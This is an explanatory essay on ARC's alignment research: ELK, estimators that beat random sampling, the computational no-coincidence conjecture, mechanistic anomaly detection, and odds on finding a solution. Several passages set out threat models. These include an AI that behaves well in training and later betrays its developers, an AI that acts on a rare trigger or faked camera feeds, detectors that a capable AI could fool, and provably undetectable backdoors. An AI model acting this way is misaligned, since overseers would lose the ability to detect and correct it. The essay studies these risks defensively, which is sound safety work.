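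The first phase used networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the leading methods tended to be variations of sampling. The strongest ones replaced random inputs with a carefully spaced set of points and skipped neurons that rarely fired. *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, a survey of the entries by the contestant jamesrahenry (2026), describes how far the mechanistic methods trailed. Team Puffi added a compressed version of the fourth-order cumulants to ARC's method with K = 3. This cut the error at the last layer by 77% and beat the full K = 4 version with about a two-hundredth of the computation, but the error was still about eight times that of the well-spaced samples.

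The same team's best-scoring entry combined the two approaches by sampling and then correcting the sampled answer with a mechanistic calculation for the first nine layers. The correction lowered the error by about 18% on average and helped on 34 of 50 networks. Another contestant proved that, for an idealised version of these networks, no fixed set of up to 66,048 positively weighted points could do noticeably better than the best set already in use. Further improvement therefore has to come from arithmetic that takes less compute or from methods outside that class, such as ones that adapt to the network's weights. ARC's prediction could therefore still be right about the best possible algorithm, though in Phase 1 it was wrong about the best algorithms people could find.

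For the second phase, the organisers made the networks 1,024 wide and 16 deep, to give methods like cumulant propagation a better chance. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error of such methods depends on depth divided by width. That ratio was 1/8 in the first phase and 1/64 in the second, the same as in the four-layer networks where ARC had beaten sampling. A good mechanistic result in the second phase would extend the known success to deeper networks, but it wouldn't show that the method works as depth grows at a fixed width. Submissions closed on 17 October 2026, and no final ranking for either phase appears to be public as of early December.

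### A counterexample from an AI

ARC also tried to prove a stronger claim than its principle. With t samples, the squared error of sampling falls like 1/t, so the sum of these errors over all values of t grows without limit, as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … does. ARC conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always does slightly better, so that its squared errors across all budgets add up to a finite total. This condition was attractive because it is completely formal, so ARC could have asked an AI to search for estimators that satisfy it without having to define "mechanistic".

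Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) reported on 4 December, in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, that an internal OpenAI model had found a counterexample after about six months of work. They checked it in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The counterexample disproves the version of the conjecture that counts how often an algorithm looks up values, and means the version about computing time is very likely false. Several particular problems, including random logic puzzles, do allow the improvement. But some forms of sampling achieve it too, so even there it isn't unique to mechanistic methods.

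ARC considers this only a small setback for the matching sampling principle, which requires matching sampling, not beating it. That seems logically right, since the counterexample doesn't contradict the weaker claim. But it does rule out the most promising way to make ARC's central term precise. Hilton and colleagues also call the effort, which took about a year of one person's work, a strategic mistake, because they could have predicted that AI would soon be able to settle such a formal question.

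This episode was very different from a round of the ELK game, in which a breaker who describes a dishonest reporter has to persuade people that training could produce it. Here the builder's claim was a mathematical statement, and a computer could check the refutation.

### From an estimate to a safer model

ARC wants to use these estimates to make an AI's catastrophic failures rarer. The quantity of interest is E[C(M(x))], where M is the AI, x is a possible input and C is a catastrophe detector that outputs 1 if the AI's response is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. The average is therefore the probability of catastrophe. Winer describes the intended process in four steps:

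1. Watch the training run and detect structure as it appears in the weights.
2. Turn that structure into advice for a mechanistic estimator.
3. Use the estimator, with a description of the inputs the AI will meet, to estimate the probability of catastrophe.
4. Train the AI to make that estimate smaller.

Ordinary training can't penalise a failure that never occurs in training, so an AI that waits for a one-in-a-billion signal before acting against its developers would almost certainly go unpenalised. A good enough estimator would account for the signal even if nobody had ever sent it, and training could then remove the behaviour. Watching the training run is also meant to help if the finished weights are too scrambled to analyse.

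Step 3 requires a description of real inputs, including facts that can't be calculated, such as how many users will ask for help with homework. ARC is willing to learn this description from samples. Winer argues that training has optimised the AI's weights to look good to people, and may have optimised them to fool people, while nothing has optimised the world's data in that way. ARC had spent little time on this by June 2026, but Winer thought it had become a set of well-defined technical questions.

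### Two assumptions

When Christiano returned to lead ARC in 2026, he said the plan rests mainly on two bets. The first is that all computational phenomena have good explanations. If billiard balls in a simulation end up on one side of the table more often than expected, people studying it can eventually work out why, and he thinks neural networks differ only in being far more complex. This is close to what mathematicians call the no-coincidence principle.

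The second bet is that finding an explanation isn't much harder than finding the phenomenon it explains. When mathematicians discovered surprising patterns by hand, they could usually explain them by hand too. Gradient descent now finds much more complicated patterns, and Christiano hopes that a similar search could find the explanations. He considers the second bet much riskier than the first.

Together, these two bets replace the original bet that some scheme is safe and competitive in every plausible world. The first assumes that whatever training produces has an explanation, where the original assumed that a safe scheme exists. The second replaces the requirement that the scheme be competitive. Either bet can now fail without the other, whereas when an ELK scheme failed, it was hard to tell whether honest reporting was impossible or only uncompetitive.

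They are also easier to test. A researcher can choose a network, give an estimator and a sampler the same computing budget, and measure how far each one's estimate is from the true average. This doesn't require deciding what a model "knows" or whether a story about a future AI is plausible. People still have to judge whether an estimator counts as mechanistic, because a method with hidden sampling could have low error while offering no protection against a model that recognises tests.

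### What ARC doesn't have yet

The biggest gap is in the first two steps of the pipeline. Winer says ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial case in which structure in a computation makes the ordinary estimate fail and advice repairs it. ARC also has no catalogue of the kinds of structure that can occur, or a settled way to write them down.

Its best guess is that advice should be a form of compression. AlphaZero, an AI that learned board games by playing against itself, has a very short description: the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed. That description determines every weight, but computing the weights from it means repeating the whole training run. The advice might therefore be a series of programs, each longer than the last but faster to run. Winer calls these thoughts half-baked, and says good small examples would be a huge win and continued failure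 to find them would be "a huge red flag".

The detector C is another gap in ARC's plan. It might be a group of AI systems that investigate whether a response is suspicious, and a more capable AI could fool them. ARC believes its research can deal with this too, but treats it as a separate problem from estimation. In the SmartVault, this is the original ELK problem. If the detector sees only the camera feed, even a perfect estimator will rate a plan with a fake diamond as almost certainly safe.

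Mechanistic anomaly detection was supposed to catch that case, but ARC has mostly set it aside for now. According to Winer, nobody has turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, let alone produced serious evidence for it, and he can't say how it would work. Some of his colleagues remain optimistic, but they are currently working on why models do well in training.

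## What could show that the newer proposal fails?

The builder's current proposal is ARC's plan to explain a model's behaviour. The breaker could show that it fails by describing a counterexample, such as a model whose behaviour has no explanation or one whose explanation would take far too long to find.

### Coincidences without a reason

The hope that explanations always exist goes back to the mathematician Timothy Gowers, whose no-coincidence principle is that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) gives the digits of π as an example. Mathematicians believe that each digit from 0 to 9 appears a tenth of the time in the long run, though nobody has proved it. They believe it because if 11% of the digits were 3s, there would have to be a reason, and they see no sign of one.

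A reason here means an explanation in the sense used by the Alignment Research Center (ARC). ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* describes such explanations as open to revision, unlike proofs. This openness makes reasons easier to find than proofs, but also makes the principle harder to refute.

One reader objected that many mathematical facts are true for no deeper reason. If a complicated simulation runs for 15,000 steps without stopping, there may be no better explanation than the run itself. Hilton replied that a coincidence is outrageous only if it is too unlikely to expect by chance, given how many things one could have looked at. For example, ten bits can describe 1,024 possibilities. If each has a 1% chance of happening, about ten will happen by luck, and those need no explanation.

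David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, raises a harder case, the Hadamard conjecture, in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), a series of posts on why he became sceptical. The conjecture is that square grids of 1s and −1s with mutually perpendicular rows exist in every size that is a multiple of four. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect this to be true, but he and his colleagues couldn't find a simple reason for it. ARC therefore has to believe that the conjecture is false or that it is true for a reason nobody has found yet. The breaker can't disprove the second option, because the informal principle doesn't specify how long it should take to find a reason.

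### A version that could be false

ARC tried to make the principle precise with its computational no-coincidence conjecture. The conjecture concerns reversible circuits, which are built from logic gates that can each run backwards, so no two inputs give the same output. Let C be a reversible circuit that turns 3n bits into 3n bits, and let P(C) be the property that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros.

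With n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If C scrambled its inputs at random, each of these would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that ends in ten zeros. We would expect about 1,024 such outputs, and the chance of getting none would be roughly e^(−1024), or 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵. Some circuits do have the property, but for a reason. For example, one that flips every bit turns ten final zeros into ten final ones.

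The conjecture is that there is a verification algorithm V that takes a circuit C and an advice string π, runs in polynomial time (no more than some fixed power of the input's size), and satisfies two conditions:

1. For every reversible circuit C for which P(C) is true, there is a π of length polynomial in the size of C such that V(C, π) = 1.
2. For 99% of random reversible circuits C, there is no π such that V(C, π) = 1.

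V is allowed to accept some circuits that lack the property. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits alone and scrambles the other 2n. The first n bits then don't affect whether the output ends in n zeros, so only the 2ⁿ settings of the middle n bits matter. Each has a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of giving such an output, so the chance that none does rises to about 37%. V has to accept every circuit of this kind that has the property. The only visible reason for the property is that the first n bits don't change, so V will also accept many circuits that narrowly lack it. Condition 2 allows this because random circuits almost never leave their first n bits unchanged.

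If V had to reject every circuit without the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which is roughly the claim that if every "yes" answer to a problem has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, so does every "no" answer. Hilton and most complexity theorists think NP = coNP is false. With the 99% condition, V only has to detect structure that makes a circuit look different from a random one.

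To refute the conjecture, someone would have to show that every V that meets condition 2 fails condition 1. One unexplained circuit isn't enough, because the builder can add it to V as a special case. An infinite family of circuits isn't enough either if someone can prove that they all have the property, because that proof can serve as the advice. The breaker therefore needs an indirect argument that unexplainable circuits exist. As De Bona points out in *Amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture* (2025), a refutation would also prove NP ≠ coNP, and hence P ≠ NP.

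A proof may be no easier to get. ARC suspects that the conjecture is true but that the standard axioms of mathematics can't settle it, because nobody can rule out that some circuit has the property by luck. The builder can realistically aim for a particular V that nobody can beat. ARC's researchers have randomly generated small circuits with the property, and each time the reason they had it was obvious, but the reason could be harder to find in larger circuits.

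Nobody appears to have published a proof or a refutation as of early December 2026. De Bona has a partial result that, given an extra assumption about how one problem of this type translates into another, the conjecture implies a stronger version of itself, in which V wrongly accepts an arbitrarily small share of circuits. Each round of the argument multiplies that share by at most 1 − δ, for some fixed δ. If δ were 0.1, 44 rounds would be enough to get from 1% to 0.01%. De Bona leans towards thinking the conjecture is false. The stronger version is closer to NP = coNP, which is a reason to doubt it, but V may slow down so much from round to round that the argument never reaches the stronger version.

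Circuits are also only a stand-in for neural networks. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, took a first step towards a version about networks. They needed random networks whose outputs on different inputs are nearly independent, because otherwise a strange-looking pattern might be quite ordinary. They showed that deep and very wide random networks, with suitably scaled weights, behave this way exactly when the function σ at each neuron is nonlinear and has mean zero:

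E[σ(z)] = 0, where z is a standard Gaussian.

Tanh meets this condition. ReLU meets it only if 1/√(2π), about 0.4, is subtracted from its output. With ordinary ReLU, the signals from two uncorrelated inputs have a correlation of about 0.32 after one layer, 0.49 after two and 0.60 after three, and it keeps rising towards 1. With the shifted version, the correlation stays at 0.

Dunbar and Aaronson propose a new coincidence for these networks: no input in a given set produces an output whose values are all negative. Their proposal provides a test case for ARC's conjecture but doesn't show whether the conjecture holds for it. They think we should expect to find inscrutable circuits inside AI models if the conjecture is false. A refutation alone wouldn't show that AI models contain such circuits, since training might never produce them. ARC says a refutation might lead it to change direction,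 unless the conjecture fails for a reason unrelated to explanations.

### Scrambled programs and hidden backdoors

The breaker has stronger results, from cryptography, against the hope of *finding* explanations. Most cryptographers believe that programs can be scrambled using indistinguishability obfuscation, which changes a program's code but not what it does. If two programs of the same size always give the same outputs for the same inputs, nobody with realistic computing power can tell which one a scrambled program came from.

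Related theorems concern backdoors, secret triggers that change how a model behaves. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that whoever trains a model can plant a backdoor that no efficient test of the model's inputs and outputs will find. For some simple kinds of model, even reading the weights doesn't reveal it. Christiano, Hilton and two colleagues then used obfuscation to show that no efficient method, even one given the full code, can recognise the trigger in every possible program. Dunbar and Aaronson cite work by both groups as a reason model internals have been hard to analyse theoretically.

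If the cryptographic assumptions hold, these results refute the claim that some efficient algorithm can take any finished model and find whatever is dangerous in it. They don't refute the no-coincidence conjecture, which only requires good advice to exist. Suppose someone scrambles the circuit that flips every bit, producing C. The advice can consist of the original circuit and the random choices used to scramble it. V repeats the scrambling and checks that the result is C and that the original circuit has the property. This advice is short and easy to check, but nobody could work it out from C alone.

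### Watching the training run

ARC wants to watch training as it happens because anyone who had watched the scrambling would already have the advice. In the same way, factoring a number with hundreds of digits may be infeasible, but someone who saw another person multiply the two primes already knows the factors.

In the "train and explain" version of its matching sampling principle, the Alignment Research Center also gives the explainer the random seed s that the training algorithm uses. The seed determines the initial weights and the random choice of data at each step, so the explainer can follow the entire run.

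The builder previously needed an efficient way to get from the finished parameters θ to an explanation π, and obfuscation makes that impossible in the worst case. The builder now needs to get from s to π, which may be easy even for a model whose finished weights are unreadable. The breaker's scrambled model is still a plausible case, but it no longer defeats the scheme by itself.

The explainer can also output claims that nobody could verify from the weights. Suppose training tries many random settings and keeps one whose average output is unusually high by luck. An explainer with access to the search can output this fact, even if it has no short proof. ARC accepts unverifiable advice because its accuracy requirement applies to the estimator and explainer together.

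The breaker can still reply that an attacker could do the scrambling before training starts, for example by using a secret key to prepare the data, so the seed wouldn't contain the secret. Matolcsi also asks what would happen if a company had stopped training models from scratch and was only adapting one it built in 2024. As he understood ARC's position, this could be fatal to the plan, and the company might have to train a new model. Michael Winer of ARC says that ARC believes watching training is necessary for making probes that an adversary can't defeat, but nobody has shown that it is sufficient.

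### Which facts need an explanation?

Matolcsi put the chance of ARC's full plan working at about 0%, while his colleagues usually said 10–20%. He worried most about facts that a model learns from data. For example, GPT-2, an early language model, follows "Barack" with "Obama". The full reason is in American politics, not in the weights, so an explanation of the model has to take this fact as given. But if the explanation can also take as given that the model behaves nicely when asked to, it is useless for alignment. Matolcsi couldn't see how to decide which facts an explanation may take as given.

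ARC's plan at the time was to score explanations so that a search with limited compute would explain the most important things first. Matolcsi thought this could go wrong too. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity accounts for both. A search rewarded for deeper explanations might use up its compute rediscovering Newton's theory before it reached the model's plans to deceive anyone.

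Christiano replied in 2026 that the plan had changed. Everything inside a computation now needs an explanation, and only facts about outside data can be taken as given. For example, ARC had once thought an explanation could accept that a chess queen is worth nine pawns. Now the estimator is supposed to estimate how much losing the queen reduces a particular program's chance of winning, more accurately than someone who plays out many games.

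ARC also no longer ranks facts by importance, and it relies on the estimator's computing budget to handle unstructured details. Where it needs facts about data, it prefers simple ones, such as the fact that "Obama" follows "Barack", over ones like "this model always behaves nicely", which is about as complicated as the model itself.

Matolcsi's objection showed that ARC's claim was too vague to test. Christiano's reply fixes much of that, but it makes the plan more ambitious. If ARC now fails to explain a chess program, it can't dismiss the unexplained part as a fact about the data.

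The reply is weaker for models that rely on other agents. People explain full supermarket shelves by saying that competent staff have the job of filling them. A similar explanation for the diamond on the SmartVault's screen, that a competent AI wants it to be there, would be true whether the AI protected the diamond or faked the picture. If the AI delegates its job to another AI, the explanation may have to rely on the second AI's goals in the same way. Christiano agrees that an aligned AI might fail to align the systems it builds, and offers it only the same techniques that ARC offers people.

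### When a new reason is harmless

Mechanistic anomaly detection relies on noticing when the camera shows a diamond for an unusual reason. Matolcsi imagines a robber who attacks with a swarm of nanobots, and an AI that builds its own swarm to save the diamond. If no training example involved nanobots, the detector may raise an alarm even though the diamond is safe. He thought even a new type of drill might cause a false alarm, while his colleagues expected false alarms only in more outlandish cases. He wasn't sure they were disagreeing about anything definite, because there was no algorithm to examine.

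Defining the usual reason more broadly causes the opposite problem. An AI might behave well throughout training because that helps it gain power, and later betray its developers for the same reason.

As a remedy, ARC suggested deleting some of the AI's planned actions and predicting what the cameras would then show. If the AI was actually protecting the diamond, the cameras might show an empty pedestal, but they would all show the same thing. If it was faking the pictures, some cameras would show a diamond and others wouldn't.

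In Matolcsi's counterexample, a robber tries to fake the camera pictures and an honest AI protects every camera. If half of the AI's actions are missing, the robber can take over half the cameras, so the pictures disagree and the test wrongly flags the AI. Matolcsi reports that ARC had no solution. This is a real counterexample to a definite proposal, whereas his other objections to anomaly detection mostly show that no definite proposal exists.

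Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, found that detectors could do well on some tasks but that none was effective across all the models and tasks tested. These results don't settle whether ARC's proposal fails, because the detectors don't use the kind of explanation ARC is trying to build.

### Estimates lost in the noise

ARC also plans to use explanations to estimate the probability of a catastrophe, which is a clearer target. An ARC researcher who replied to Matolcsi was particularly worried that very small estimates would be "lost in the noise".

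Suppose a model acts catastrophically on one input in a billion. An estimator that only matches the accuracy of 10,000 samples can have a typical error of √(10⁻⁹ / 10⁴), or about 3 × 10⁻⁷, which is around 300 times the true probability. The matching sampling principle could therefore be true and still not help with this model. ARC expects its estimators to do much better than sampling on trained networks, but the principle doesn't guarantee that.

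Some dangerous inputs are even harder to handle because nobody can produce them. ARC gives the example of a model that behaves dangerously when given the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factored. Developers would need to train this behaviour away without being able to trigger it.

The ARC researcher thought the work was best justified by a more modest goal, developing a formal theory of explanations good enough to apply to neural networks, which would probably be useful for something. After Matolcsi pressed the point, the researcher agreed that any realistic use in alignment would still have to deal with facts learned from data. The modest goal is easier to defend, partly because the breaker can find little to attack in a claim as broad as "useful for something".

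### What would count as failure

At present, nobody can formally refute the matching sampling principle, because it requires the estimator to be mechanistic and ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Only this requirement makes the principle interesting, since ordinary sampling already meets its conditions on time and accuracy. ARC's most promising substitute for a definition was the stronger conjecture about total error, which an AI disproved in December 2026.

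Once a definition exists, the most damaging result would be a theorem showing that some training runs can't be explained even by watching them. The theorem would identify a network architecture for which every mechanistic estimator fails on some training algorithm, no matter which explainer runs alongside the algorithm within the allowed time. This would undermine ARC's current plan as obfuscation undermined the analysis of finished weights. If the theorem relied on strange training algorithms that no developer would use, ARC could still restrict its claim to gradient descent.

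Experiments could also provide strong evidence against the plan. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano gives less than a 50% chance that explaining a behaviour is not much harder than finding it. He says in the comments that ARC is prepared to give up on any method that scales worse than training. Suppose explaining a small network takes as much compute as training it, but each tenfold increase in training compute multiplies the compute needed to explain the network by 100. After two such increases, explaining the network would take 100 times as much compute as training it. That would be enough to reject the method, but other methods might still scale better.

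ARC can't yet measure a trend like this, because it can't explain even the simplest models in AlgZoo, a collection of tiny networks trained on algorithmic tasks. One of them has 432 parameters and was trained to find the second-largest number in a list. The inputs come from a known distribution, so ARC can't blame a failure on unexplained facts about the world. Christiano says explaining the AlgZoo models would be a huge milestone. Matolcsi wrote that he would be extremely impressed by one method that could explain several networks doing different algorithmic tasks, so he and Christiano would accept much the same test. Christiano thinks that if ARC's approach fails, there is a significant chance of finding out within 6–12 months.

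## What does slow progress say about whether a solution exists?

In ARC's ELK report of December 2021, Christiano and colleagues expected real progress by the end of 2022, either in solving the problem or in clearly understanding why it is so difficult. Christiano gave a 25% chance of major progress within a year that "qualitatively changes our picture". The researchers saw little reason yet to think they were stuck. If they did eventually get stuck, they expected the problem to look very different by then.

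### What had happened by the end of 2022

By the end of 2022, ARC had run its prize contest, which produced neither an unbroken scheme nor a hard case that captured the difficulty. After a year, ARC mainly had a new question about the presumption of independence, which it had published a paper on and called an open problem central to its approach to ELK.

Whether the forecasts came true depends on what counts as progress. The paper set the direction of ARC's work for the next four years, so there is a decent case that it changed the picture in the way Christiano had in mind. The claim that the shared forecast came true is harder to defend, because ARC had a better idea of what it wanted but no strong argument that such a thing exists or that it can't exist. The prediction about getting stuck held up better, since by 2023 ARC was working on questions that hardly appear in the ELK report.

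Christiano gave a 75% chance that 2022 would bring no major progress, so his forecast was hardly bad even if nothing that year counts. If the chance of major progress were 25% every year, five years without any would still happen about 24% of the time (0.75⁵).

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has reported mixed progress in its later years. In November 2025, Eric Neyman wrote for ARC that conceptual and theoretical progress that year had been the fastest since he first interned there in 2022. He credited most of it to the more specific goal of doing better than random sampling. By June 2026, ARC could beat sampling on some random networks but still didn't fully understand any non-trivial case of learned structure.

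### Odds for different events

The odds Christiano has given since 2021 don't necessarily form a single declining series. In the 2023 podcast interview *Paul Christiano*, Dwarkesh Patel asked him how likely ARC's work on explanations was to succeed. He gave a 10–20% chance of the best case, in which explanations reflect reality and work for every use ARC had in mind, and a higher chance of useful intermediate results. When he returned to lead ARC in 2026, he gave about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals.

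| When | Event | Christiano's odds |
|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | A worst-case solution to ELK exists | Perhaps 50% |
| December 2021 | Major progress on ELK within a year | 25% |
| 2023 | The work on explanations succeeds completely | 10–20% |
| 2026 | ARC achieves its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its labour obsolete | About 10% |

The first row is only about whether something exists. The others also depend on whether people find it, and the last has a deadline and demanding goals. ARC would have to find explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently, extend the method to models trained on real-world data, and use the explanations to answer questions about behaviour that sampling can't answer.

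The deadline may be close. In a second interview, Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano sees roughly a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down. Suppose, for illustration, that each year carries a one-in-three chance of making ARC's labour obsolete. If the goals are achievable and ARC has a chance h of reaching them each year, its chance of getting there first is

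h / (1 − (1 − h) × 2/3).

Very different beliefs about whether the goals are achievable then lead to the same 10%:

| Chance that the goals are achievable | Yearly chance of reaching them if they are | Chance of success in time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4% | 10% |
| 50% | 8% | 10% |
| 25% | 18% | 10% |

Someone who is nearly sure that ARC's goals are achievable could therefore give the same odds as someone who doubts they are. The fall from 50% in 2021 to 10% in 2026 doesn't show that Christiano has become more pessimistic about whether a solution exists.

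His forecast that ARC has a significant chance of recognising failure within 6–12 months is about ARC's own approach. If explaining a network turned out to scale much worse than training it, that approach would fail, but a worst-case solution that doesn't use explanations could still exist. In 2023 he thought that if the work on explanations failed, the most likely reason would be that ARC had wanted something incoherent or intractably difficult. That would count against explanations as ARC conceives them more than against other kinds of solution.

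### Five years with no answer

Nearly five years after the ELK report, nobody has published a worst-case solution or a clear argument that none can exist. How much this should change someone's mind depends on how likely each of those results was to appear by now.

Let h be the chance of finding a solution in a given year if one exists, and let g be the chance of finding a clear impossibility argument in a given year if no solution exists. Call a year silent if neither turns up. If a solution exists, n silent years in a row have probability (1 − h)ⁿ. If none exists, they have probability (1 − g)ⁿ. By Bayes' rule,

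odds that a solution exists after n silent years = starting odds × ((1 − h) / (1 − g))ⁿ.

Suppose the starting chance is 50%, which means odds of 1 to 1. With h = 20% and g = 0, five silent years multiply the odds by 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. Odds of 0.33 to 1 are a chance of about 25%. Other values give quite different results:

| Yearly chance of finding a solution, if one exists (h) | Yearly chance of finding an impossibility argument, if none exists (g) | Chance that a solution exists after five silent years |
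|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 25% |
| 5% | 0 | 44% |
| Any value | The same value | 50% |
| 20% | 5% | 30% |
| 5% | 20% | 70% |

The first row is roughly the argument a pessimist might make, that if a solution existed, somebody would have found it by now. That argument requires h to be high and g to be low. In the last row, five years with neither a solution nor an impossibility argument make it *more* likely that a solution exists, because an impossibility argument would have been easier to find.

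Years without an answer are fairly clear evidence that the question is hard. Suppose someone in 2021 thought it equally likely that the question was easy, with h and g both 25%, or hard, with both 5%. The probability of five years without an answer is 24% if the question is easy and 77% if it is hard. After those five years, the chance that the question is hard therefore rises from 50% to about 77%, while the chance that a solution exists does not change. The chance of an answer in the coming year falls from 15% to about 10%.

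Nobody knows the real values of h and g, but there are reasons to think h is a little higher. A builder needs only one scheme that works, while an impossibility argument has to cover schemes that nobody has proposed. Even if no general solution exists, there may be no single case that defeats every scheme, because each plausible world may have some scheme that works in it. But people would have to attack a candidate scheme for years before they could reasonably call it a solution, which lowers h. With h = 5% and g = 2%, the chance that a solution exists falls from 50% to 46% after five years. This change is small compared with the disagreement over the starting probability.

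### A compact solution would be easier to find

The calculation treats all solutions as equally easy to find. But Christiano hoped for a compact one, and a short general method should be easier to discover than a scheme with a million separate parts. The failure to find a solution so far is therefore stronger evidence against a compact solution than against a complicated one.

Suppose someone starts with a 25% chance that a compact solution exists, a 25% chance that only a sprawling one does, and a 50% chance that there is none. Suppose also that their chance of discovering this in any given year is 20% if a compact solution exists, 1% if only a sprawling one does, and 5% if there is none.

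| What exists | Chance at the start | Probability of five silent years | Chance afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A compact solution | 25% | 33% | 12% |
| Only a sprawling solution | 25% | 95% | 34% |
| No solution | 50% | 77% | 55% |

In this invented example, the chance that some solution exists falls only from 50% to 45%, but the chance that a compact one exists halves. A compact solution could still be very hard to find, but this is the strongest way to turn slow progress into an argument against the original hope. It requires showing only that people would probably have found a simple solution by now, not that alignment is impossible. The strength of the argument depends on how much people have searched.

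### Who was looking

The search lasted five years, but very few people worked on it. When the Alignment Research Center (ARC) was recruiting for early 2022, *ARC is hiring!* listed two research staff, Christiano and Mark Xu. ARC hoped to add one or two more.

| When | ARC's theoretical research staff |
|---|---|
| Around the end of 2021 | Two |
| Mid-2023 | Three permanent members and between zero and three temporary ones |
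| September 2026 | Five full-time researchers |

The 2023 figures come from the Alignment Research Center's *ARC is hiring theoretical researchers*, which also records that ARC paused hiring in January 2024 and expected to reopen in the second half of the year. The most recent figures come from ARC's staff list. If ARC averaged three to five researchers, the whole effort comes to perhaps 15–25 researcher-years, about as much work as one university research group would do over the same period.

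It may make more sense to count researcher-years than calendar years. If a solution exists and each researcher-year has a 1% chance of finding it, 20 researcher-years would fail to find it 82% of the time. That failure would only lower the chance that a solution exists from 50% to 45%, even if no impossibility argument could ever turn up.

Contestants and readers also contributed ideas, but the prize contest lasted only about two months. In *My research methodology*, Christiano wrote that many people worked on alignment but very few took the kind of approach he recommended.

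ARC's founder, Christiano, was also away for part of this period. He led the theory team in mid-2023, then went into government, where, according to his website, he was technical lead at the US AI Safety Institute and at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Hilton served as ARC's executive director before Christiano returned to the post in 2026.

Christiano's absence doesn't explain the slow progress very well, because Neyman's report of unusually fast progress came out in November 2025, before Christiano returned. His absence does show how small the search was, since one person changing jobs could remove a third of the permanent staff.

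### Five years of looking for what?

What ARC was looking for changed over this time. In 2021 and early 2022 it wanted a training method that produces an honest reporter. By mid-2023 it had spent about a year on a formal theory of explanations, which it still described as an approach to ELK. Since 2025 it has worked mostly on matching or beating random sampling.

If only the first year counts as a direct search for an honest reporter, the pessimist's case is much weaker. With h = 20% and g = 0, one year without a result lowers the chance that a solution exists from 50% to 44%, while five such years would lower it to 25%. The later years are still evidence about whether ARC's approach through explanations works, but they aren't further failed attempts to train a reporter.

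The changes of target could be a sign of progress. Researchers often advance by replacing a vague question with a better one, and matching sampling is a much better question than "what is a reason?" But a group that keeps changing its goal can also go a long time without clearly failing at anything. In June 2026, ARC's Michael Winer wrote that the two most recent public accounts of its research no longer covered much of what it considered central. One of them, Matolcsi's list of objections, was only about a year old.

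The vague problem statement has a similar effect. Christiano and colleagues wrote in 2021 that they didn't expect a formal definition of ELK until somebody had solved it. Without a definition, people can disagree about whether a year was silent. For example, the results on obfuscation are a clear obstacle to analysing finished weights, so someone could reasonably say they partly fulfil the 2021 forecast, even though they don't show that alignment is impossible.

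The calculation also ignores partial results. ARC needed extra assumptions to break the best contest entries. If counterexamples keep getting stranger as schemes improve, that is some evidence that the builder is getting closer, even if no year ends with a solution. This evidence is weak for ELK, because ARC largely stopped playing that version of the game before the trend could become clear.

### How long do theory problems usually take?

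Christiano's optimism in 2021 rested partly on his impression that theorists surprisingly often either solve a problem or see clearly why they can't. If he is right, five years without either might look like a bad sign. It might mean that worst-case alignment isn't the kind of problem that fits this pattern.

But the rule has no time limit, and some well-known problems have taken much longer. P versus NP dates from 1971 and is still open after 55 years. Christiano concedes that it is hard, but points to what he calls consolation prizes, which are results about why it is hard to prove that certain problems are hard. Theorists have shown that several broad families of proof techniques can't settle the question, which is substantial progress but still far from an answer.

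The Unique Games Conjecture is a closer comparison, because it concerns whether an efficient algorithm exists. A unique game is a puzzle in which each variable gets one of k colours. Each rule links two variables, and the colour of one determines the only colour the rule allows for the other. If some colouring satisfies every rule, it is easy to find by colouring one variable, following the rules from there, and starting again with another colour if they conflict.

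The trouble starts when a colouring can satisfy only *almost* all the rules. In 2002, Subhash Khot conjectured that for every small ε > 0 there is a number of colours k for which it is NP-hard to distinguish between these two kinds of puzzle:

1. Some colouring satisfies at least a share 1 − ε of the rules.
2. No colouring satisfies more than a share ε of them.

An efficient algorithm for telling them apart would have corresponded to a solution, and a proof of the conjecture to an impossibility argument (assuming P ≠ NP). For more than two decades nobody found either. Partial results pointed both ways. In 2010, Arora, Barak and Steurer found an algorithm much faster than exhaustive search, which made some people doubt the conjecture. In 2018, Khot, Minzer and Safra completed a proof of a related result that went roughly halfway towards proving the conjecture.

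Then, in October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the conjecture, with a version that a computer can check. Scott Aaronson, a complexity theorist, described it that month in "The Mathocalypse". Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the problem for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

Two people could have drawn opposite conclusions from those 24 years without an answer. Suppose both started at 50%. One assumed that an efficient algorithm, if one existed, would have a 10% chance of being found each year, and that an impossibility proof would never be found. By 2026, this person would have put the chance that an algorithm existed at 7%. The other assumed the reverse and would have put it at 93%. Both would have done the arithmetic correctly, and the first would have turned out to be right, but the lack of an answer gave them no way to choose between the two assumptions.

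Neither example disproves Christiano's rule, since he said only that such problems are surprisingly rare. The examples also make the field look slower than it is, because problems become famous partly by staying open. A fair test would start from a list of problems written down before anyone knew which were easy, and count how many were settled after five years, ten years and so on. Christiano doesn't offer such a count, and he admits he doesn't know how to define the category of problems he means.

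### Problems with a precise statement

Another advantage of unique games over worst-case alignment is that everyone agrees on what would settle the question. A proof of the conjecture would have to establish one exact statement, and a computer could check whether it did. A proposed solution to ELK would have to work in all plausible worlds, and people would still disagree about which worlds are plausible.

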